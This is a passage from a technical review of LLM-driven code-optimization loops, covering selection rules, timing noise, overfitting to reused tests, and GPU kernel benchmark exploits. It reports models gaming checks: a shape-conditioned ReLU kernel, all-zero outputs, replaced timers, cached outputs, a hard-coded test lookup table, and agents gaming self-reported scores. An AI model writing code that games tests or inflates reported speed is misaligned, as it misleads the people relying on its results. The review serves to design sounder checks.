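| No unfamiliar edit | 36.04 | 1.77× | 5.36 | 1.15× |
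| No instructions to combine | 34.11 | 1.70× | 4.90 | 1.13× |
| None of these parts | 25.38 | 1.53× | 3.64 | 1.12× |

Selection mattered far more than anything in the prompt. Changing only the selection rule lowered the Python result by 11 points, slightly more than removing every part at once. The replacement rule picked the programs with the highest speedup, but the paper doesn't specify whether they still had to pass the public tests. If they didn't, incorrect programs could have ranked highest, and the comparison would provide little evidence about the value of keeping varied programs.

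With ChatGPT, the other methods' first choices for Python were wrong at least 27.18% of the time. Gao and colleagues say that SBLLM reduced this error rate by 17.18%, which leaves 10.0% if they mean percentage points or 22.5% if they mean a relative reduction. They do not report how many of these wrong programs had passed the public tests.

With a fifth round, results kept improving on Python but got worse on C++. They suggest that too many rounds risk overfitting to the public tests. That is plausible with an average of 2.8 tests per problem, but they don't report public test pass rates by round, so the decline could also be due to new bugs unrelated to overfitting, or to chance.

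### Eight attempts per step

*LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, 2025) uses a simpler rule. At each step, its search loop replaces the current program with the fastest rewrite that passes the tests, or keeps the current program if none passes. To produce the rewrites, a model first describes the current program's algorithm and data structures in words. The loop then finds the eight library programs with the closest descriptions, each paired with a faster version, and prompts a model for one rewrite based on each pair.

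They call this a variation of beam search, which usually carries several candidates from one step to the next, though theirs carries only one. As they define it, the rule selects only from the current program's eight rewrites, so a step can replace that program with a slower one.

Four steps of eight rewrites each require 32 program evaluations. With Qwen3-Coder, this search produced an average speedup of 8.70× on PIE's C++ programs. An earlier retrieval method, which generated 32 rewrites of the original program and kept the fastest correct one, reached 4.23×. About half of the improvement came from searching in steps, and the rest came from matching programs by description instead of by code. According to an appendix to *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search*, the first step gave the largest gain, and later steps added smaller ones.

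Anupam and colleagues contrast their results with the 1.55× speedup that Gao and colleagues' SBLLM achieved on PIE with GPT-4. The results aren't directly comparable, because Gao's team used different models and timed programs on real hardware, while Anupam's team used a simulated processor.

The simulator is slow, so the search measures speed on only five fixed tests per problem. Anupam and colleagues justify this with a correlation of 0.89 between run times on those five tests and run times on the full suite. But they calculated it across the programs in the PIE test set. The search picks programs that are fast on the five tests, and the correlation could be weaker among those.

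Anupam and colleagues also examined how much the correctness check mattered. With GPT-4o, picking the fastest program regardless of correctness led to a wrong choice on only 5 of 973 tasks (0.5%) over four steps. For ten programs from another model, they used a tool that checks whether two programs behave identically within set limits. It confirmed eight, and the other two differed only in extra line breaks. These results are encouraging, but ten programs is a small sample, and the 0.5% error rate depends on what the tests can detect. The 973 "held-out" items are programs that were not in the library, and the paper does not describe a separate set of tests for grading them.

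### Drawing parents by chance

Always building on the fastest program can leave a loop stuck with a poor algorithm. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Self-Evolution for Algorithmic Code Optimization*, start instead from several different plans, such as a greedy algorithm and dynamic programming, and write a program for each. They then draw parents at random, with a probability proportional to each program's reward:

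*P*(*i*) = *F*(*i*) / (*F*(1) + *F*(2) + … + *F*(*n*)).

Three programs with rewards of 5, 3 and 2 would have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being selected, so a slow program with one good idea can still contribute.

The model divides the chosen program into parts, such as input handling and the main algorithm, and rewrites only the part it identifies as the cause of the low reward. It can also combine parts from two parent programs. The loop stores notes on which changes helped or hurt, for the current task and for later ones.

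Hu and colleagues tested this on 623 contest problems, allowing each method 30 candidates per task. One of the alternatives repeatedly revised the best solution so far, in the manner of EffiLearner and *Afterburner* (2025), a similar loop built around models trained for the task. These are the average scores of the model Qwen3-235B on Python and C++, relative to human solutions, with higher scores being better:

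| Method | Running time | Memory use over time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 24.26% | 32.76% |
| Revising the best so far | 47.98% | 47.82% |
| AlphaEvolve (population-based, reproduced) | 48.73% | 49.03% |
| Controlled Self-Evolution | 48.88% | 50.17% |

Having a loop mattered much more than how it chose parents. The loop added at least 15 points on memory use over time, and the extra components of Controlled Self-Evolution added another 2.4 points over the plain chain. On running time, Controlled Self-Evolution and the plain chain differed by less than a point.

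These scores also can't show whether the search broke correct programs, though they are a reasonable way to compare speed. Hu and colleagues measured efficiency only on tasks the model had solved in one attempt, and if a method found no valid program, they used that first solution instead.

### With and without earlier candidates

Hajizadeh and Jana tested whether a loop should keep its earlier programs as candidates. EffiPair normally adds each revision to its pool and can return any program in it. On EvalPerf, this version produced faster programs over successive rounds, while pass@1 stayed the same or rose. Without the earlier candidates, programs became slower in several rounds, and pass@1 sometimes fell after earlier gains.

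On the larger Python projects in SWE-Perf, the version without retention gained only 0.76% on average, less than the 1.21% from choosing the best first draft without refining it. The comparison is a little uncertain because the averages cover different numbers of tasks (120 and 125), and Hajizadeh and Jana don't specify which version of the loop they modified.

Keeping earlier programs gives EffiPair's model programs to compare and lets the loop return an old program when the new ones are worse. A loop that always revises the newest candidate could also get the second benefit by saving the fastest passing program it has found.

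But saving the best program prevents only the regressions that the loop measures. If a later candidate is faster and passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs, the loop will return it instead of an earlier correct one.

### The case for a looser rule

*Improving Code Efficiency with Iterative Refinement using LLMs*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a loop called ICER with a more relaxed rule. The paper reports that strict rules, which accept only measured improvements, were prone to system noise and to overfitting the seen unit tests. ICER prioritizes correctness and exploration, which according to the paper leads to a better balance of accuracy and speed on unseen tests.

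Only the abstract is available. It doesn't include the exact acceptance rule or any results on unseen tests, so we can't tell how large the benefit is or whether it comes from that rule.

The claim doesn't necessarily conflict with the EffiPair results. EffiPair has strict criteria for the program it returns, but it keeps slower revisions, which can serve as comparisons in the next round. A loop could likewise continue from a slower candidate while saving the best one. The problem with noise, at least, is easy to demonstrate.

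### The fastest of 100 equal programs

Suppose 100 candidates all take exactly 100 milliseconds, and the loop times each once. If the timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%, the recorded time of candidate *i* is

*t*(*i*) = 100 + 5*z*(*i*),

where each *z*(*i*) is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum of 100 such draws is about 2.5, so by symmetry the expected minimum is about −2.5. The apparent winner will therefore have an expected time of 100 − 5 × 2.5 = 87.5 milliseconds. It looks 12.5% faster, although all the programs are equally fast.

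The illusion grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with more careful timing. The last column assumes that the loop averages 60 timings of each candidate, as Emami and colleagues do, which reduces the noise from 5% to about 0.65%.

| Equal candidates | Expected maximum draw | Apparent saving, one timing each | Apparent saving, 60 timings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2% | 0.5% |
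| 8 | 1.42 | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Timing the winner again and discarding the first measurement removes the false improvement, because the new error is independent of the one that made the candidate win. The winner's expected time on the second measurement is 100 milliseconds. Averaging that with the original 87.5 milliseconds would give 93.75, which keeps half of the false improvement.

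Timing the winner again corrects the reported speedup, but it doesn't help the loop find a better program. If one of the 100 candidates really takes 95 milliseconds, it will come first in a single round of timings only about 8% of the time. Averaging 60 timings of every candidate would almost always identify it, but that would take 6,000 runs instead of 100.

A strict chain suffers from the same problem over time. If it compares each of 100 equally fast candidates with the best time recorded so far, the second has a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of new records is

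1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The log would show about four improvements in a row, none of them real. By then the best recorded time would be about 87.5 milliseconds. A candidate with a true runtime of 95 milliseconds would have only about a 7% chance of beating that, so the loop would usually reject the first real improvement it found. Timing the current best program again alongside each new candidate would prevent this.

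Timing the candidates again helps because the measurement error changes from run to run. But rerunning the visible tests normally won't expose a wrong program that passed them, because it will pass them again.

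## Why a few reused tests let wrong programs through

Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a share *p* of the inputs that users supply. A test with a randomly chosen input misses the error with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *k* such tests, chosen independently of each other and of the program, it passes all of them with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Share of inputs with wrong answers | Passes 3 tests | Passes 20 tests | Passes 300 tests |
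|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 86% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The benchmark of Waghjale and colleagues has, on average, about three visible tests and 20 held-out tests per problem. A program that is wrong on a fifth of all inputs would pass three tests about half the time, but would nearly always fail at least one of 20. A program that is wrong on one input in a hundred would usually pass all 20.

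The formula holds only if the tests are independent, and real tests often resemble each other. If 20 tests consist of four groups of five near-duplicates, they may catch no more than four tests would, and the program with a 20% error share would then pass 41% of the time instead of 1.2%. No number of tests that use only sorted lists would catch the faulty binary search.

### Choosing the fastest survivor

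Now suppose a loop has ten candidates. Six are correct and run 1.5 times as fast as the original, and four are wrong on 20% of inputs but run three times as fast. The loop returns the fastest candidate that passes, so it returns a wrong program whenever at least one of the four gets through. If their errors are independent of each other, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − 0.8³)⁴ = 94% with three tests, and

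1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)⁴ = 4.5% with 20 tests.

With three tests, the loop returns wrong programs mostly because it selects for speed. If it picked at random among the passing candidates, it would return a wrong program only 24% of the time.

The measured speedups would hide the problem. With three tests, the measured average would be 2.9×. Counting each wrong program as a 1.0× speedup, as Shypula and colleagues do, lowers the average to 1.03×. With 20 tests, the measured average falls to 1.57×, but the corrected average rises to 1.48×.

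The result also depends on how the four programs' errors overlap. If all four fail on the same inputs, they pass or fail together, and the loop returns a wrong program 51% of the time with three tests and 1.2% with 20. If no input makes more than one of them fail, three tests can eliminate at most three programs, so the loop always returns a wrong one. With 20 tests, it does so 4.6% of the time.

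Generating more candidates increases the risk. With 100 candidates in the same proportions and independent errors, 40 are wrong, and the chance that at least one of them passes all 20 tests is 37%.

### Resampling until something passes

A loop could avoid selecting for speed by returning the first program that passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this procedure in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. The model writes a program from the task description. If the program fails, the model starts again from the same description without feedback, so the tests only filter its programs.

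Let *r* be the share of drafts that are correct, and *f* the probability that a wrong draft passes. If the tests never reject a correct program, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

*r* / (*r* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Extra attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. If 60% of drafts are correct and wrong ones fail on 20% of inputs, 75% of accepted programs are correct with three tests and 99% with 20.

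*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also allows for tests that reject correct programs and for a loop that picks at random among the accepted programs. If the loop makes *N* attempts at a task, the tests' acceptance of wrong programs lowers its chance of returning a correct one by at most *N* × *f*. With five attempts and *f* = 1.2%, the loss is at most 6 percentage points. With *f* = 51%, the limit is uninformative even for two attempts, because it is above 100 points.

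Extra attempts become actively harmful when tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of drafts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. A wrong draft passes the tests 25% of the time. Their formulas give the following results for tasks on which all earlier attempts failed:

| Attempt | Chance the task is easy | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
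|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

The model is no worse at programming on later attempts, but those attempts are mostly on hard tasks because it usually solves the easy ones on the first. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt is harmful on balance. With unlimited attempts, 72% of the returned programs would be correct, so a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would still do better.

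Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, then ran those that passed the original tests on the larger EvalPlus test sets. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger sets. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.

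In one failure, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Some other programs counted as "wrong" were only too slow for the larger tests, which would be a different problem in an optimization loop.

The models are old, and poor tests on a subset of tasks caused much of the effect. Stroebl and colleagues also didn't test refinement. The limit on accepted programs assumes that every draft comes from the same distribution, whereas a useful revision makes a correct program more likely. But revising in response to test results also makes those tests a less reliable check.

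### A guarantee for candidates chosen in advance

Suppose someone fixes *N* candidates before seeing any of the tests. A given program with an error share above *e* passes all *k* independent random tests with probability at most (1 − *e*)ᵏ, which is at most exp(−*ek*). The chance that any of the *N* programs is this bad and still passes is therefore at most *N* exp(−*ek*). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk *d* and solving for *e* gives

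*e* = ln(*N*/*d*) / *k*.

So with confidence 1 − *d*, every candidate that passes all *k* tests is wrong on at most this share of inputs. In the machine learning lecture notes *COS 511*, Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove the same result in terms of the number of examples needed.

For 100 candidates and 95% confidence, ln(100/0.05) is 7.6. With three tests, the formula gives a limit of 253%, which is uninformative because no program can be wrong on more than 100% of inputs. With 20 tests the limit is 38%, and with 1,000 it is 0.76%. If there are a million candidates instead of 100, the limit with 1,000 tests rises only to 1.7%, because *N* appears inside a logarithm. Testing many candidates is therefore fairly safe if the tests did not influence them.

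### Why feedback weakens the guarantee

A refinement loop breaks that condition because each new candidate depends on how earlier ones did on the same tests. Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers and 1,000 visible tests. The first candidate guesses at random, and the loop reports which inputs it got wrong. The model then adds a list of those inputs to the program and reverses the answer for each one. The revised program passes all 1,000 tests but is still wrong on about half of new inputs. A program with that error rate that was fixed before testing would have almost no chance of passing them all.

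The loop in this example never showed the model an expected answer. Reporting only the number of tests passed would slow the process, but the model could still change one answer at a time and keep the changes that raised the score. If the loop reported only whether every test had passed, each failure would give the model almost no information.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general rule for analysts who repeatedly check ideas against the same reserved data. The probability of a misleading result is at most the probability for an idea chosen in advance, multiplied by the number of different sequences of answers the analyst could have received.

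For a refinement loop, imagine fixing the model's random choices beforehand. The program it returns then depends only on the feedback. If the feedback can take *a* different values in each of *n* rounds, there are up to *aⁿ* possible programs, and this number replaces *N* in the formula. The count must include programs the loop never actually wrote, because different test results would have led to them. The table gives the limits for 1,000 tests and 95% confidence:

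| Feedback to the model | Possible programs | Limit on error share |
|---|---|---|
| None, 100 candidates fixed in advance | 100 | 0.76% |
| Whether all tests passed, 5 rounds | 32 | 0.65% |
| Whether all tests passed, 100 rounds | 2¹⁰⁰ | 7.2% |
| The same, but stopping at the second failure | 5,051 | 1.2% |
| One of 1,000 possible running times, 5 rounds | 10¹⁵ | 3.8% |
| Result of each test, 5 rounds | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ | none |

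The fourth row uses a result by Dwork and colleagues. If one of the two possible answers can occur only a few times, there are far fewer possible sequences of answers, so the tests can stay reliable for more rounds.

When feedback gives a separate result for each test, adding tests no longer makes the guarantee useful. Each round multiplies the number of possible programs by 2ᵏ, which adds 69 percentage points to the limit however large *k* is, so the limit exceeds 100% after two rounds. *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses a similar count for a search over prompts, based on the number of possible answers per round and the number of rounds. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) points out that if the final selection reused the search data, a guarantee would have to cover every program the model could generate.

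These limits describe the worst case, so a loop without a guarantee may still return a correct program. But Dwork and colleagues also show that reuse can mislead an ordinary, well-intentioned analyst. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random yes-or-no labels, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst selected attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the reserved data, then combined 500 of them into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets but about 50% on new data. The analyst had used the reserved data only to confirm individual attributes, but this favored attributes that matched the reserved labels slightly by chance, and combining them added up those small matches.

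*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) compares this to program search, where the loop takes the analyst's place and the code overfits. AI agents that build machine-learning models face a similar problem. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which choosing the final model by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes part of this gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents gaming the scores they reported themselves.

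### When the tests are in the prompt

If the prompt includes the test inputs and expected outputs, the model doesn't need several rounds to fit them. For the list-search task, it could write:

```python
def find_table(items, target):
    known = {
        ((1, 3, 5), 5): 2,
        ((2, 4, 6, 8), 4): 1,
    }
    return known.get((tuple(items), target), -1)
```

This program passes all three visible tests from the earlier example, since −1 is the right answer to the third. It is also right whenever the target is absent, but nearly always wrong when it is present. The same approach would pass 1,000 visible tests. The formula (1 − *p*)ᵏ no longer applies, because the model chose the program after seeing the tests.

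Real models rarely need to go that far. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models adapted their code to visible tests even when told not to. In one case, failing code built the same empty dictionary that appeared in a test. Ahmed and colleagues give a subtler example from Django, a framework for building websites. The visible test checked that a page displayed one simple dictionary as JSON, a standard text format. The revised code converted values to JSON and showed a placeholder whenever that was impossible. It passed this test but failed a held-out one, in which the page had to use Python's notation for a value that JSON cannot represent.

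Hiding the test helped only a little in their experiment. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14 of the 22 repairs that passed the generated test failed the held-out tests, compared with 8 of 14 when the model received only a pass/fail flag. Reducing the feedback can't make up for having a single test, which may itself be faulty. As in the resampling example, these were also harder cases, because the loop revised only code that had already failed.

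### When more rounds do no harm

A loop that generates only correct programs will return a correct one, however long it runs and however few tests it uses. Feedback can also help the model correct a wrong program. Suppose the binary search fails a visible test that looks for 5 in [5, 1, 3]. The model could pass the test by adding a special case for that list, but the program would still make errors on other unsorted lists. It could also pass by recognizing that the list need not be sorted and going back to a linear search, which would fix all of those errors.

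That test is useful because someone chose it to check for a likely mistake. Random testing might take hundreds of inputs to expose an error that one well-chosen case exposes every time. A second unsorted list would catch a program that special-cases the first, unless the model had been given that list too.

When tests are weak, the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends heavily on how often the model writes correct ones. Suppose a loop accepts the first program that passes three random tests, and wrong drafts fail on 20% of inputs. If only one draft in ten is correct, 82% of accepted programs are wrong, compared with 2.6% if 95% of drafts are correct. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) makes a related argument that, when programs are chosen on separate data, the model doesn't have to be reliable as long as it is likely to produce a good program within the allowed number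 of attempts.

A preference for simple changes could help for the same reason as limited feedback. If 20 bits are enough to describe all the ways the tests influenced the returned program, there are about a million possible programs, and the limit at 1,000 tests is 1.7%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why AI agents that repeatedly query the same validation data often overfit so little, and its title suggests a similar explanation.

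Some evidence suggests that a small test set can be enough. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that choosing a program by its score on 60 examples did not overfit, because the chosen program's score fell about as much on held-out examples as the other programs' scores did. But the held-out examples came from a different distribution, so the comparison can't give a clean estimate of overfitting.

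Even a model that writes mostly correct programs offers little protection if its wrong programs are its fastest. Suppose 95 of 100 candidates are correct and the other five are wrong on 20% of inputs, again with independent errors. If those five are the fastest, a loop with three tests will return one of them 97% of the time, compared with less than 3% if speed is unrelated to correctness.

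## How a program becomes fast only on the tested inputs

A program can be wrong and unusually fast if it skips work that the tests don't check. The best-documented examples are GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. They operate on tensors, arrays of numbers with a given shape, such as 4,096 rows by 393,216 columns.

Much of the evidence comes from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. KernelBench runs the kernel on five random inputs and compares its output with the reference program's, allowing a small numerical error. All five inputs have the same shape and come from the same distribution, and the prompt shows the model how the benchmark generates them.

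### Only positive inputs

The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the right output was always identical to the input. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that works like this:

```python
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216):   # the shape used in the tests
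        return x
    return real_relu_kernel(x)
```

The kernel does nothing at the tested shape, and it scored a speedup of 374×, the highest in the study. It runs a genuine ReLU kernel at every other shape, so testing it on new shapes would not reveal the problem. Reversing the sign of the test inputs does reveal it, because the correct output is then all zeros but the kernel returns negative numbers.

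Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the input shape fixed and vary the values. They run each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and reject it if it fails on any of the four. Kernels failed most often on the negated inputs.

Simple arithmetic would also have raised suspicion. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its benchmark, recommends comparing every claimed time with the hardware's physical limits. A real ReLU at this shape has to read 1.6 billion numbers and write as many, or 12.9 gigabytes in total. The H200 processor that Zhang and colleagues used moves at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a genuine kernel to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least about a second, whereas the Stanford lab measured about 7 milliseconds for its enlarged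 ReLU task on an older H100.

### Outputs too small to check

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. In KernelBench's softmax task, each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. With 16-bit numbers, the benchmark accepts errors of up to 0.01, about 4,000 times the average share, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that all-zero outputs pass 4 of 60 tasks at 16-bit precision, and 2 of 60 at 32-bit precision, where the tolerance is 0.0001. Two kernels in their own results had benefited from such weak checks. One split each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so that a row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored 1.741×, and for two days they thought it was their best result.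 The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×. They investigated it only because no kernel for this task could be that fast.

More random inputs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the right answers would again be tiny. An all-zero output would fail on a row with a single value of 100 and zeros elsewhere, where the right answer for the large value is almost exactly 1. The chunked kernel would still pass that test at 16-bit precision, because it gets the large value right and is off by about 0.001 elsewhere. A row with two values of 100 in different chunks would expose it, because the kernel returns 1 for each instead of 0.5.

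Agarwal and colleagues propose three other checks. The first divides the size of the error by the size of the correct output, which gives 100% for an output of zeros. The second measures how much of the output the kernel wrote, and the third tests known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. They say any one of these would catch both kernels, but the second would probably miss the chunked kernel, since a row total of 384 implies that it filled all 384 chunks.

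### Sizes that fit exactly

GPU kernels process data in blocks. If a row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel has to pad the empty slots with a value that won't affect the result. Softmax adds up the exponentials of the numbers in a row, so the padding should be −∞, whose exponential is 0. A kernel that pads with 0 instead adds 1 to the total for every empty slot. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. The error doesn't appear with a row of 256 numbers, because that leaves no empty slots.

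*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) includes this fault in its test of a checker on 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and nine faulty. For each kernel and number format, the checker generates 30 inputs, mixing convenient sizes such as 256 with awkward ones such as 3 and 1,025, and compares the outputs with those of a 64-bit reference program. It caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Its verdicts were also right on five types of GPU, in a test that added one more correct kernel and one more faulty one.

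Testing awkward sizes helped most clearly with softmax. The faulty kernel failed 13 of 30 random cases. It failed 6 of 10 when the checker used only awkward sizes and none of 10 when it used only convenient ones.

Sarkar planted the faults, basing them on errors that earlier work had documented in model-written kernels. The results therefore measure how well the checker works, not how often models make such errors. Nine faults are also a small test of the checker. If they were a random sample, a checker that catches only 72% of faults would still have a 5% chance of catching all nine.

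Six of the nine kernels were also wrong at nearly every size, and Sarkar says they passed a benchmark-style check mainly because its tolerance was loose. One of them left out a factor of ½ in the GELU function, which doubles every output (1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1). Unless nearly all the outputs were tiny, a check that accepts this error must be much looser than KernelBench's, so the comparison may make existing benchmarks look worse than they are.

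### Constants that are right for every input

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary loop on 200 KernelBench tasks and reported "fake speedups of 50-120x". They attribute these to kernels that exploit loopholes in the benchmark, including kernels with hard-coded outputs. But neither of the two kernels they print as examples appears to overfit the tests.

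The first, with a speedup of 51×, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all zero except on the diagonal. The kernel multiplies each row by the matching diagonal entry. The speedup is inflated because the reference program carries out the full multiplication, including the zeros, which takes far more work to get the same answer.

The second kernel, with a speedup of 124×, does contain a hard-coded value. The task was badly designed because, near its end, it applies softmax to one number *x* at a time, which always gives e^*x*/e^*x* = 1. The kernel uses the constant 1 and ignores the result of the earlier calculations. No ordinary input would expose this shortcut, because it is correct.

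After Lange and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, their average speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49×. Most of those tasks had an inefficient reference program, so the drop can't be used to measure overfitting. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) describes the same incident as one in which kernels passed on the tested shapes and failed on others. That may be true of some of the kernels, but it doesn't fit the two printed examples.

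Zhang and colleagues found three similar tasks in which the right output is always zero. One of them replaces every positive number with zero, then every negative number. GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that just return zeros for all three tasks and scored 71×, 34× and 235×. Unlike the softmax kernels, these were correct on every input, but Zhang and colleagues dropped the tasks because they didn't measure skill at writing kernels.

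### Exploits and honest mistakes

Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU kernel deliberate. The shape in its condition exactly matches the tests, and the model wrote a genuine kernel beneath that condition, so it could write a correct ReLU. This is strong evidence that the model took the shortcut on purpose, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive. The prompt had shown the model how the inputs were generated, so it may have treated positive values as part of the task.

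Another GPT-5.5 kernel contains what looks like an ordinary mistake. It calculates a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is mathematically correct, but it subtracts two numbers that can be large and nearly equal. For 10,000 and 10,002 the variance is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic both terms round to 100,020,000 and the result is 0. Programmers have long made this mistake because the formula needs only one pass over the data. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original test inputs, but it rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs and to 0.089 when they divided them by 100.

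Some doubtful kernels survived even the four sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues asked two models to review the 453 remaining kernels that were faster than PyTorch. Both reviewers flagged the same six, of which Zhang and colleagues judged these four to be genuine hacks:

| Task | What the kernel did | Speedup | Why it passed | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hinge loss | Matched targets to rows instead of columns | 8.3× | The average over a billion random entries barely changes | Predictions that differ between columns |
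| Cumulative product | Stopped when the running product reached zero | 4.3× | The later products are zero too | An infinite value after that point |
| Scaling 32 vectors | Divided by √32 without measuring their combined length | 1.1× | Each vector already had length 1 | A vector of zeros |
| Recurrent network | Started from zeros instead of random numbers | 1.0× | The starting values hardly matter after 512 steps | A very short sequence |

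The label "hack" is debatable for at least two of them. The hinge-loss kernel could contain an indexing error, since using the right targets should take about as long. A small test would catch it. If both rows of predictions are [1, 0] and the targets are [1, −1], the correct average is 0.5, but the kernel returns 1.

The cumulative-product kernel's speedup depends on the test inputs, though its answers seem to be correct for all finite numbers in left-to-right arithmetic. The printed code stops only when the product is exactly zero. The test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the product became too small to store and was rounded to zero within about the first 150 of the 32,768 numbers in each row. Zhang and colleagues say that long runs of values above 1 would break the kernel, but on such inputs it would keep going and lose its speed advantage.

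When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated the four kernels again, the problems disappeared. Seeing the inputs may have encouraged the shortcuts, but a second attempt can also avoid an accidental error by chance.

Other exploits target the measurement and have little to do with test inputs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 259 calculated in lower precision than the task required and converted the result back. Another 134 replaced the functions that measure time, and 100 moved work to where the timer didn't record it. A further 67 saved the correct output during the correctness check and returned it during timing. Using fresh inputs for the timed runs and checking those outputs too would expose this last group, but no choice of inputs would expose the replaced timing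 functions.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, describe a milder case in which models passed by calling PyTorch's functions instead of writing kernels in the required language. This raises the score without showing the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, but the outputs can still be right on every input.

### When specialization is legitimate

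Binary search is a sound replacement for linear search if the task promises sorted lists. Similarly, a kernel can be written for one input size if the task promises that size. In one task with 64 channels (layers of values at each position), GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that runs exactly 64 times. Because the count is fixed, the compiler can unroll the loop and keep its values in the processor's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but it would skip any channels beyond the first 64 without warning.

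Both model reviewers labeled this a hack, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them because the task specified 64 channels and human programmers write kernels the same way. Their decision seems right, although a check that rejects larger inputs would make the kernel safer with almost no overhead.

Veit proposes settling such questions in advance with a written contract for each kernel, stating which shapes and values it accepts and how accurate it must be. A kernel whose contract covers multiplying matrices of any size has to pass at sizes outside the benchmark, while one whose contract covers only 64 channels doesn't. If a contract limited ReLU to non-negative inputs, returning the input unchanged would be correct.

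Real workloads can help decide which inputs a kernel should support. Yang and colleagues collected 440 input shapes for 30 operations from the systems that run AI models at Alibaba. The model's design fixes some dimensions, while others depend on how much text the system is processing, from a single token (a word or part of a word) to a long prompt. A kernel can safely specialize for the fixed dimensions, but it will fail in normal use if it works for only one text length.

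A kernel can also be correct at many input shapes but fast at only a few. Lange and colleagues checked correctness under several settings but optimized speed for only one. On new shapes, their kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, but a kernel for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept it.

### How much the corrections matter

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench, giving each five independent attempts per task and keeping the fastest correct kernel. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup over PyTorch of 1.43× under the usual rules and 0.88×, a slowdown, after their corrections.

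Most of this drop comes from a change in PyTorch settings, not from overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also switched on a faster mode for matrix multiplication, which many users would have on anyway. On tasks that combine several operations, that change alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the extra test inputs lowered it further to 0.85×.

The extra inputs mattered more on the 100 single-operation tasks, where they reduced the average speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of one extreme result among 100, but replacing the 374× ReLU kernel with one that only matched PyTorch would still lower the average by about 6%.

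On 35 of the benchmark's 250 tasks (14%), at least one kernel that had passed the original tests failed on the extra inputs. This isn't an overfitting rate, because it counts a task even if only one of the seven models failed, and it includes ordinary numerical errors.

### What a loop would select

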